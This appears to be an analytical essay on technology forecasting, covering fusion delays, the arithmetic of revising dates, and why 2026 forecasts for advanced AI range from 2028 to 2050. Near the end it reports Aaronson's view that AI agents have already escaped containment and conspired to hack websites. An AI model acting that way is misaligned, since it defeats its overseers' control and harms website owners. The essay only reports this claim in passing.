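Under Gott's rule, the median date moves two years later each year. One of those years is the year that has passed, and the other is added because another year without success is further evidence that the problem is hard. Peter Turchi, a physicist with 60 years in the field, recalls this pattern in fusion. In *Fusion power's future*, a 2022 letter to *Physics Today*, he writes that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away at 20 and 30 years away at 30. He calls fusion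 a problem "where the only time scale is the elapsed time". The 1976 plan fits his memory, since fusion research was then twenty-odd years old and the reference reactor was 22 years off. The recent dates don't fit, because Turchi thinks a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away, while the companies expect one in the 2030s.

Turchi adds that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Engineers could build and test those engines quickly, so they had a better guide to progress than how long they had been trying. Fusion experiments may be too large and expensive to build and test that quickly. The example also shows why famous cases of slipping dates are a biased sample, because people stop telling the joke about a technology once it arrives.

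Most forecasts fall between a known date and Gott's rule. Take the lognormal curve used earlier, with a median wait of 12 years and a sigma of 1. If the first year passes without arrival, the median moves about five weeks later. After ten years without arrival, the median is nine years later than it was originally, and still 11 years away. After 20 years, it is 13 and a half years away. A forecaster who made no mistakes and learned only that the event hadn't happened would therefore have said "about 12 years" three times in two decades.

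A steady date isn't evidence of accuracy, and it can be a worse forecast than one that keeps moving later. In 1977, 1982 and 1987, Japanese experts expected a traffic control system for large cities in 1996, 1997 and 1998 respectively, although the description of the system varied a little. In 1992, when the date was only a few years off, they moved it to 2003, and the system still didn't fully exist in 2009. The experts may still have had good reasons to be confident in the 1980s.

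### Why revisions should average zero

If forecasters know that they will probably have to postpone a date, it seems that they should do it now. A constant hazard rate of 5% a year shows why they shouldn't. The mean wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years. There is a 95% chance that the coming year passes without the event, in which case the expected date moves one year later. There is a 5% chance that the event happens, in which case it comes in year 1 instead of year 20, which is 19 years earlier. The average change is:

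0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0

The forecaster expects to postpone the date 19 times out of 20, but in the remaining case the technology arrives so far ahead of the date that it offsets the small delays. A forecaster who added a year in advance would be too late on average.

In general, today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If it doesn't, the forecaster already has a reason to change it. The same rule applies to probabilities. If a technology that hasn't yet arrived has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 40.1%. After a year, the chance of arrival by the original deadline becomes 100% if the technology has arrived and falls to 37.0% if it hasn't. Weighting those two figures by 5% and 95% gives 40.1% again. Probabilities are more useful than mean dates for testing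 forecasters, because the mean date can be infinite.

The rule doesn't hold for medians. In the same example, the median is year 14. It has a 95% chance of moving one year later and a 5% chance of moving 13 years earlier, so on average it moves about 0.3 years later. Forecasters usually publish medians, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's dates can drift later on average.

The public sees a long series of delays and, at most, one early arrival. Until a technology arrives, the record can't include the early arrival that would balance the delays. An early arrival can beat the forecast by a wide margin, as it did with Dolly the sheep.

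### Revisions that do count against a forecaster

Repeated misses are stronger evidence when the forecaster claimed to be sure. A calibrated forecaster who gives a median date, then a new one each time the last passes, will see three such dates pass without the event one time in eight. The metastasis surveys come close to this pattern, with dates of 1993 from the 1977 survey, 2007 or 2011 from the 1992 survey, and 2023 from the 2009 survey. Missing all three would be only weak evidence against the experts.

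Now suppose that each date is the late end of an 80% interval, and that the forecaster gives it a 10% chance of passing without the event. Three misses in a row should then happen one time in a thousand. The misses don't have to be independent for this to hold, because the forecaster sets each new interval knowing that the previous one has failed. Someone who repeatedly misses with narrow intervals should have widened them much earlier.

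The same arithmetic can test the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. If the hazard rate had been constant and the median wait had always been 30 years, the chance of 70 years passing without a power plant would be about one in five. With a median wait of ten years, it would be one in 128. The record is therefore compatible with always forecasting 30 years, but not ten.

Another bad sign is that a forecaster's revisions are predictable on average, not just usually in the same direction. Suppose a failed experiment justifies a ten-year delay, but the forecaster moves the date back by two years in each of the next five years. After the second revision, an observer could guess the third, so the forecaster should have made the whole change at once. Kokotajlo's median for AI moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which doesn't suggest this kind of slow response. One technology rarely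 has enough revisions to be sure, so a proper test would average the changes in a forecaster's probabilities over many technologies, including those that arrived.

A forecaster who changes a date should explain what went wrong. Helion has explained little, according to *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026). The company's website used to carry a prediction that Orion, its first power plant, would produce electricity by 2028. The site now says Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase, and an executive has said full power won't come before 2029 or 2030. Helion had also said that Polaris, an earlier prototype, could demonstrate "net electricity" (producing more than the machine consumes) as soon as 2024. It has replaced that goal with "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only turning some fusion energy into electricity.

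Helion says "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, but Neuhauser points out that the term is common in the industry and that every fusion developer is working towards this milestone. The new wording lowers the threshold, so Helion could claim success without doing what it first promised. Two physicists have also published papers this year questioning whether Helion's approach can work at all. One of them, Timothée Nicolas, thinks the company's assumptions are wrong by orders of magnitude, which Helion disputes. If he is right, postponing full power by a year or two is far too small a revision.

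Researchers who blame a lack of funding offer an explanation for the delay that is becoming easier to test. Private companies have raised more than $14.2 billion since 2021, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global fusion energy investments hit record $4.48 billion* (2026). That may not be enough, since 67% of companies in the 2026 survey named funding as their biggest short-term problem, and they estimated that a working plant would need another $2.7 billion on average. Paz-Soldan now gives a "decadal timescale" for pilot plants, provided investment continues. If the companies get the money they say they need and pilot plants are still a decade away in 2036, lack of funding will no longer explain the delay.

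## Why do current forecasts for advanced AI differ by decades?

People who forecast advanced AI use much the same evidence, such as test results and company reports, and some of them comment on one another's drafts. Yet as of 2026, their median dates range from 2028 to 2050.

The table sets each date beside what the forecaster counts as arrival. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates come from the April update by the AI Futures Project. Ord's Forethought essay gives his own date and that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. The dates from AI experts and superforecasters come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Portfolio reports the date from AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, and Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts.

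| Forecaster | When stated | What counts as arrival | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Progress as fast as is technically feasible (made explicit in August) | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", which must pass a short list of tests | None | August 2028 |
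| Lifland | April 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo | Same as Kokotajlo | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A general AI system, which must pass harder tests, including one in robotics | None | October 2032 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | None | 2038 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
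| Erdil | About 2025 | Full automation of remote work | None given | 2045 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | Same as superforecasters | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

The last two dates are earlier than the panel expects. Its experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, both on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, which they considered only 80% likely. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their median without the assumption is about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the typical answers to separate questions.

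The AI Impacts date comes from answers researchers gave before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, although the results came out only in September 2026. Only 10% of the people invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

Some companies have given earlier dates than anyone in the table. Anthropic, for example, predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that prediction about a 6% chance of being right.

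### How much comes from the threshold?

Comparing the same forecasters' dates for different thresholds gives an estimate of the threshold's effect. Kokotajlo expects AI that matches top experts about one year after automated software engineering, and Lifland expects it about three years after. Metaculus users put their two thresholds four years apart.

Kokotajlo's April forecast for AI that matches top experts was about mid-2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is similar, but AI only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile rather than the very best. Comparing forecasts for these two thresholds narrows the gap between Kokotajlo and the experts from 22 years to 21. The institute also requires the system to be on sale, to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and to convince most of the panel. If those requirements add two or three years, differences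 in the threshold account for about four of the 22 years, less than a fifth.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are more directly comparable because they use nearly the same threshold. In November 2023, Kokotajlo's median for automating 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. Erdil now says 2045 for full automation of remote work. Ord notes that Erdil's dates have moved earlier since 2023, so the two were at least 18 years apart then.

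A loose definition can have a larger effect. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them think AGI already exists, 24% expect it within two years, and 19% expect it in three to five, which puts the median answer between 2029 and 2031. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and did not require it to beat strong professionals in every occupation. The sample is small, and the respondents may differ from the institute's experts in other ways, so the definition may not account for the whole twenty-year difference.

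### Two forecasters with one model

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same computer model, so their disagreement is unusually easy to trace. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland started from Kokotajlo's settings, which gave June 2028 as the date for automating software engineering, and replaced them with his own.

Lifland changed the present doubling time of METR's time horizon from 4 months to 4.5, which moved the date to October 2028. He then raised the length of task that AI must complete with 80% reliability from one year of a person's work, which Kokotajlo thinks is long enough, to his own figure of 125 years. That moved the date to December 2029, almost exactly where Lifland's own settings put it.

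Making the required task 125 times as long adds about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. In the model they take only 14 months, because later doublings come faster. The required task length therefore shifts the forecast date about twice as much for someone who doesn't expect doublings to speed up.

Neither figure comes from a measurement. Lifland thinks Kokotajlo accepts lower reliability and counts the time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Kokotajlo also argues that AI only has to handle tasks up to the length at which its abilities start growing faster than the demands on it, an argument Lifland says he doesn't fully understand. Outside the model, Lifland thinks their biggest difference is "pure vibes-level". Extrapolating from today's coding agents, Kokotajlo feels that 2027 or 2028 is right, while Lifland feels it will take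 longer.

### Will AI speed up its own development?

This question can move the date by more than any of the threshold changes above. One of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier to achieve than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, changing that parameter could move the date for automating software engineering from 2028 to 2049, which is nearly the whole spread of the table.

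Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter, so he built an eight-parameter model that doesn't use the time horizon. In his model, AI automates a share f of the work of AI research. If AI does its share almost instantly, human researchers can spend all their time on the rest, and research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% automation and 100 times as fast at 99%. Faster research makes algorithms more efficient, and better algorithms and more computing power increase f.

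The need for computing power to run experiments limits this feedback. Under Kwa's settings, making researchers 100 times as fast without adding computing power multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5.

Even so, his median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. Those exceptions cover much of what people with later dates believe, so his conclusion doesn't show that they are unreasonable.

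Kwa calls his model's settings educated guesses. One of the two that matter most is how much AI must improve for automation to rise. He assumes that algorithms now become five times as efficient each year and that computing power grows by a factor of 2.6. At those rates, going from 50% to 99% automation would take about 2.7 years at one end of his range for that setting and 7.5 years at the other. He also cannot easily test the model on earlier data, because AI automated little research before 2025.

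Ord expects much less from the feedback. In the interview summarised by 80,000 Hours, he argues that coding may not be what limits AI research, which also requires people to choose experiments, notice conceptual problems and invent new designs. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI did it instantly, research would be only twice as fast under the formula above. Ord also thinks that progress could level off even if AI had every research skill, because the remaining problems might be more complex or progress might reach fundamental limits.

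Evidence from AI companies can support either view, depending on which measure a forecaster uses. The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May and did 26% of its research and development in August with only high-level human supervision. Under Kwa's formula, researchers would be five times as fast if 80% of all research were automated, but only 1.35 times as fast if 26% were. The 26% figure is closer to what the formula requires, though it rose from 1% in about five months.

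The paper says some tentative extrapolations show AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. It also notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Naam gives such failures more weight because he finds that AI companies' agents do much worse on the companies' own research tasks than benchmarks suggest.

*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model did. The project now expects AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding, which accounts for a large part of the change.

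### Will the present rate last?

Forecasters who expect different rates of progress make forecasts decades apart, even without feedback. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. When the survey opened, the longest tasks AI had been measured completing at that success rate were 1.5 hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028.

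Eight hours is 2.4 doublings above 1.5 hours. If the trend is steady, the experts' answer implies one doubling about every 20 months, whereas METR's data suggested one about every four. AI would reach a work year (2,000 hours) at 80% success in about 2043 with 20-month doublings, or in late 2029 with four-month doublings. Most of the experts probably didn't do this calculation, but it shows that their doubts about the next few doublings are enough to produce a 14-year gap between forecasts for a work year.

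The experts' short-range forecasts soon looked too cautious. They expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. This is evidence against their view of the next few years, but weaker evidence about 2050, which depends on whether growth continues and whether software tasks measure what other occupations require.

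Several forecasters expect growth to slow because its inputs can't keep expanding as they have. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then about twofold in 2030, with growth slowing to 1.25 times a year by 2058. That slowdown delays AI by less than a year if it needs 100 times today's computing power, but by about seven years, from 2040 to 2047, if it needs a million times as much. The slowdown therefore has little effect on forecasts around 2030 but can add years to later ones, which is one reason why the later half of a probability distribution stretches so far.

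Ord gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Reasoning models improved quickly at mathematics and coding because they could attempt a problem many times and have each answer checked automatically. Most work can't be checked this way. An AI learning to run a café profitably by the same method, he says, would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. If so, trends in software may be a poor guide to when AI will be able to do all remote work. Ord also thinks AGI may need new concepts. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of respondents said it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

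### When ability becomes use

AI may be able to do a job years before companies use it for that job. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts the two separately. His median is 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives an even chance that at least ten more years pass before AI actually does half of them. Someone with these beliefs could therefore answer "2034" or "the mid-2040s", depending on which event they were forecasting.

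Alexander bases his estimate of the lag partly on personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, but regulation and training could still slow its adoption. If Erdil's "full automation" means that companies have actually replaced the workers, a lag like Alexander's would account for most of the 11 years between their dates.

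Ord thinks that even a superintelligent system could need six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. He compares it to a brilliant graduate with no experience. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they couldn't gain experience of a business crisis until one happened. This argument applies more to running a large company than to software engineering, so it supports later dates for use across the economy but gives little reason to expect Kokotajlo's threshold later.

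### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which it now defines as AI that matches top experts. The April 2026 figures below apply the shift of about 1.5 years that the group announced that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
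| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The earliest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for instance, is a guess based on a 30% chance he gave for 2040. Still, the two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025, mostly because Lifland changed his. He had initially suspected that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates. He then moved his date earlier at every revision until April 2025, which suggests he responded to the evidence too slowly. He attributes one of those revisions partly to spending time with people who expected AI sooner.

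Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that many other people's forecasts moved much earlier after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then shifted in the second half of 2025 to later dates than before those models appeared.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including new results from METR and a shorter estimate of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the task length that AI must handle from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this change makes his date about six months earlier.

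Shortening the doubling time had a larger effect. Starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours and assuming steady growth, changing the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moves the forecast date for a three-year task 18 months earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by about a year and a half in total, because the model handles growth differently. The shorter doubling time followed from measurements, while the shorter task length was a new judgement about what task length would be enough.

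By August, the group had found two other ways to estimate when software engineering will be automated, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other uses "uplift", how many times faster engineers work with AI, and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

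Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date, but the same forecasters chose the settings for all three, which makes the agreement less impressive. They admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. The uplift trend is also weak evidence because it relies on Anthropic employees' own estimates. These rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

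Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved from April 2027 to August 2028. The expected wait grew from 20 months to 25, while the AI Futures Project was bringing its dates forward. Part of the reason may be that Metaculus's threshold requires a system to pass particular tests, which somebody has to run.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecast earlier again, judging by the title of its November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. The year in the title isn't directly comparable with the medians above because it refers to an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI.

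### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027* describes events in detail and in order, so its authors can compare the story's pace with that of real events. In April they estimated that real events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August at 70 to 90%. At 75%, AI would automate software engineering in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

The increase may not mean that progress sped up, because the authors also dropped some older predictions from the calculation and changed how they scored uplift. They consider the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The mid-2026 section was less accurate. As far as they know, China hasn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, and AI companies' security is weaker than in the story. By their own measure, their largest error was overestimating how concerned the public would become about AI.

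The authors are grading their own predictions, though they publish the misses. A bigger limitation is that the predictions checked so far cover only the years when people still do most of the research. The story's fastest progress comes after AI takes over that work, and accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 can't show whether AI will then speed up research as much as the authors expect.

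## When is a later date as defensible as an earlier one?

A later date is as defensible as an earlier one when the evidence supports both about equally. This often happens when forecasters know little except that the technology hasn't arrived yet, because very different forecasts assign similar probabilities to it not arriving for a few more years.

### How little waiting settles

Suppose that in October 2026 two forecasters agree on a threshold, and each gives a lognormal curve with a sigma of 1 for the wait until it is reached. One forecaster's median wait is 6 years (late 2032) and the other's is 19 years (late 2045). These dates are close to Metaculus's for a general AI system and Erdil's for remote work, though Metaculus and Erdil use different thresholds.

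| Outcome | Chance if the median is 6 years | Chance if the median is 19 years | Forecast it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival within 3 years | 76% | 97% | Later, by 1.3 to 1 |
| No arrival within 6 years | 50% | 88% | Later, by 1.75 to 1 |
| No arrival within 10 years | 30% | 74% | Later, by 2.4 to 1 |
| Arrival in 3 years, give or take six months | 10.4% | 2.4% | Earlier, by 4.3 to 1 |

The last column shows one chance divided by the other, which is the factor by which the outcome should shift the odds. Someone who starts out thinking the two forecasts equally likely should give the later one a 56% probability after three years without arrival and 71% after ten. If the technology arrives three years from now, they should give the earlier forecast 81%.

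Three years without arrival does little to favor one forecaster over the other, because both expected it. Even the one with the earlier date gave it a 76% chance. Until a forecaster's median date passes, waiting can at most double the odds in favor of a rival, even one who was certain of a long wait, because the forecaster gave non-arrival at least a 50% chance. Arrival within three years would favor the earlier date much more strongly. Neither forecaster thought it likely, but the one with the later date gave it less than a quarter of the chance that the other did.

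On these curves, about 51 years without arrival would favour the later forecast by 10 to 1. Narrower forecasts are easier to tell apart. With the same two medians but a sigma of 0.5, reaching 10 to 1 would take about 12 years.

The two forecasts' 80% intervals run from 1.7 to 22 years and from 5.3 to 68 years, so each forecaster's median lies inside the other's interval. Even if we learned the exact arrival date and picked the forecast that gave it the higher chance, we would pick the right one only 72% of the time.

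Milestones reached before the technology arrives can separate forecasters much faster than waiting does. AI's gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 favoured the experts in the 2022 tournament over the superforecasters by 3.7 to 1, a larger ratio than ten years of waiting produces in the table. But that result tests their views of short-range progress, so it is weaker evidence about 2045. Early and late dates therefore stay nearly tied only while the forecasters' only evidence is that the technology has not yet arrived.

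### When informed people disagree

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that too many intelligent and well-informed people disagree about AI for anyone to be sure of a narrow range of years. A confident forecaster has to assume that people with equally good information and judgement are very unlikely to see things more clearly than they do, although between such peers this happens half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no one is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

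Ord concludes that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. He thinks a reasonable way to do this is to mix the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 for when AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions overlapped a great deal.

An equal mix of the two forecasts in the table has a median of 10.7 years (mid-2037) and an 80% interval from 2.4 to 47 years. To adopt that median, the person who said 2032 has to move almost five years later and the person who said 2045 more than eight years earlier. Ord's argument is therefore a reason not to dismiss a late date, but the person who chose it still has to revise it.

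One reply is that forecasters aren't all peers, because some have better models or records, and this can justify unequal weights. Giving the earlier forecast three times the weight of the later one lowers the mixed median to 7.8 years, while doing the reverse raises it to 14.6. But it is hard to say who deserves the extra weight. In a comment on *On being wrong about AI*, a 2023 post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, says he thinks some of Kurzweil's predictions rest on little more than the idea that whatever has grown exponentially will keep doing so. He still trusts them more than his own, because Kurzweil has been right more often.

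Kurzweil's record is weaker than that suggests, since volunteers rated only 24% of his predictions for 2019 true or weakly true. But people who expected fast progress on AI tests did better in the 2022 tournament, while Brooks's late dates for robots have mostly held. Nobody has a record of dating human-level AI correctly, because it can happen only once. A good short-range record is a stronger reason to trust someone's predictions for the next few years than for the 2040s.

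Better models can also leave the date unsettled. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but much of their disagreement comes from different estimates of the required task length, which neither has measured.

A more serious weakness in Ord's argument is that the answer depends on who counts as informed. Add a third person to the example, with equal weight, who is sure that the technology is centuries away, and the mixed median rises from 10.7 years to 23.6. If the third person is certain that it will arrive next year, the median falls to 4.8. Choosing whom to include matters more here than a threefold difference in weight. Public forecasts also over-represent people who expect AI early, so a mixture of them will lean early too. To decide whether someone belongs in the mixture, we have to examine their reasons, which averaging seemed to make unnecessary.

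### Who has to prove what?

People sometimes avoid comparing reasons by saying that the other side carries the burden of proof. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human ability rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. According to *Summary*, an outline of the paper posted on an effective altruism forum, one of his five reasons is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He counts long-lasting exponential or faster growth in intelligence as such a claim, and thinks people should give it a very low probability until its supporters supply many excellent reasons. Critics often use the same maxim against early dates for human-level AI, although Thorstad's own target is runaway growth.

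Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, tries to quantify the reaction "that's too wild." When someone says their startup will be the next Google, we doubt it because there are perhaps millions of startups and almost none become anything like Google. The claim therefore starts with a low probability, and the burden of proof is the amount of evidence needed to overcome it.

In 2021 Karnofsky gave a 50% chance of AI that can automate scientific and technological progress by 2060. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by then, based on little more than how long and how hard people have tried, was 13%. Going from 13% to 50% takes evidence about seven times as likely if the technology arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't. That requires substantial evidence, but not extraordinary evidence. The 2036 estimates need hardly any evidence to reconcile, because Davidson's was 8% and Karnofsky's was a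 little over 10%.

Other starting points make the burden much heavier. Karnofsky also thought there was a 15 to 30% chance that this will be the most important century in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and the chance that any particular one is the most important is tiny. Karnofsky argues that recent centuries are unusual enough to justify starting at about one in 1,000, which he admits is still about a hundred times too low for his claim. He also takes seriously the objection that the world economy has grown by only a few per cent a year for two centuries, which he says makes him especially sceptical of dates before 2036. But growth has sped up over the ten thousand years of economic history, and one extrapolation of that longer series gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, which makes an early date look less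 strange.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander says that anyone who claims AI progress will never reach some alarming level has to explain why, and should produce a model if they claim to understand the forces behind the trend. He suggests that people without that understanding might, by default, expect the current period of rapid scaling to last another seven years, because it has lasted about seven years, since 2019. They would then give it a 22% chance of ending within two years.

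This is Gott's rule applied to the seven-year trend, and it supports early dates less than it seems to. The rule also implies an even chance that the trend stops within seven years. If human-level AI needs ten more years of rapid scaling, the chance that the scaling lasts long enough is 7/17, or 41%. Applied instead to 70 years of AI research without success, the rule gives only a 9% chance of success in the next seven. People who favor later dates expect the absence of human-level AI to continue, while those who favor earlier dates expect rapid improvement to continue. Both describe the past accurately, so neither side can settle the dispute by choosing the description that makes the other's forecast look extraordinary.

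The Copernican principle doesn't establish a late date either. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, a column about Kurzweil and his followers, invokes it against prophets who expect the biggest event in human history to happen in their own lifetimes. The columnist thinks AI matching human intelligence is centuries away. The principle is a fair reason to be suspicious of such prophets, but Gott's version of it gives only a 26% chance that AI takes more than another 200 years.

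### Nielsen's range

In his 2011 essay, Nielsen asks both sides to justify their confidence. He says he would find it hard to take seriously anyone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance within a century, because such confidence would require deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with computing. He is equally doubtful of a 99% chance, because there may be a bottleneck that nobody has noticed. He also sees at least a few per cent chance that our civilisation will suffer a major setback first, since most civilisations have lasted no more than a few centuries.

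Nielsen regards both ends of his probability range for the Singularity, 0.2% and just over 70%, as extreme and says either would take considerable effort to defend. He suggests a range of roughly 1 to 50% for a moderate person. He concludes that one must either take the possibility of the Singularity seriously or give a carefully argued reason why it won't happen.

This assigns the burden more fairly, because it depends on how confident people are instead of which side they take. It also allows a very wide range of dates. Nielsen's limits for the probability of human-level AI within a century were 10% and 90%. If the hazard rate is constant, 90% gives a median date of about 2041 and 10% gives one of about 2670. On his account, a reasonable person in 2011 could have held either.

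Nielsen's range for the probability of the Singularity also depends on his decision to divide the Singularity into three steps. If he had listed ten, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, and allowed a probability of no more than 90% for each, the highest overall probability he considered reasonable would have been at most 35%.

### Aaronson's guess and what became of it

Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a reply to Kurzweil's book, argues more openly than most for a late date. He doubts that the Singularity will come before 2045, or even before 2300. Some of his reasons have little to do with the date, such as his view that enough clever people were already thinking about the subject. His most important reason comes from his own field, where mathematicians can often state a problem clearly without knowing how to solve it, and even the best of them can't tell how far away the solution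 is. He thinks it makes more sense to work on easier questions that someone must answer first. If forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", unless some unforeseen event changed everything.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He said flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a century before they arrived and five years before. Aaronson answered that physicists in the 1930s had understood quite quickly what was feasible with atomic energy. He also doubted that AI had a single key to discover, and saw it as more like cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys", each opening a door with more behind it.

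Yudkowsky had the better argument about the date. If even the best mathematicians can't judge how far away a solution is, Aaronson had no grounds for thinking it was centuries away. The million keys are a reason to expect a long wait, since many separate problems usually take longer to solve than one, but we can't infer from them whether the wait is 30 years or 3,000. A commenter on *Aaronson on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson's response, complained that "centuries" came with no justification. That is a little harsh, because Aaronson had called it a guess.

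In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said that his uncertainty about when AI would arrive was "in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know whether to think in tens, hundreds or thousands of years. Someone that uncertain can have a median estimate of centuries but should still allow a noticeable chance of early arrival. For a lognormal distribution with a median of 500 years, the chance of arrival within 20 years is less than 0.1% if sigma is 1 and about 5% if sigma is 2. A sigma of 2 fits Aaronson's description better because it gives an 80% interval from about 39 to 6,500 years.

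Aaronson reached much the same conclusion in December 2023. He wrote that he had been wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might soon transform civilisation. He thought his mistake was to place the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change, and not on those who expected none. He concluded that radical ignorance is no excuse for assuming in practice that everything will stay basically the same.

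Aaronson also defended his earlier self. Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a key to AI, but much of the progress came from making neural networks larger, which neither of them had foreseen. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have led him to predict it. This is a reasonable defence of his late median, but not of his neglect of the early years, because he needed no special insight to give them a probability of a few per cent.

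Aaronson's view changed further as AI became useful in his own work. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), he describes how GPT-5 suggested a function that he and his co-author needed for a proof. He says the suggestion should have been obvious to them, but that an AI able to fill in such steps is still a very big deal for researchers.

A year later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the Singularity seemed to have started already, though very unevenly. He recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptics like him said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, or once AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. He thinks both have now happened. For the second, he cites an OpenAI model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution covers the case with an external force and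 builds on the work of human mathematicians, and it set off a dispute over credit.

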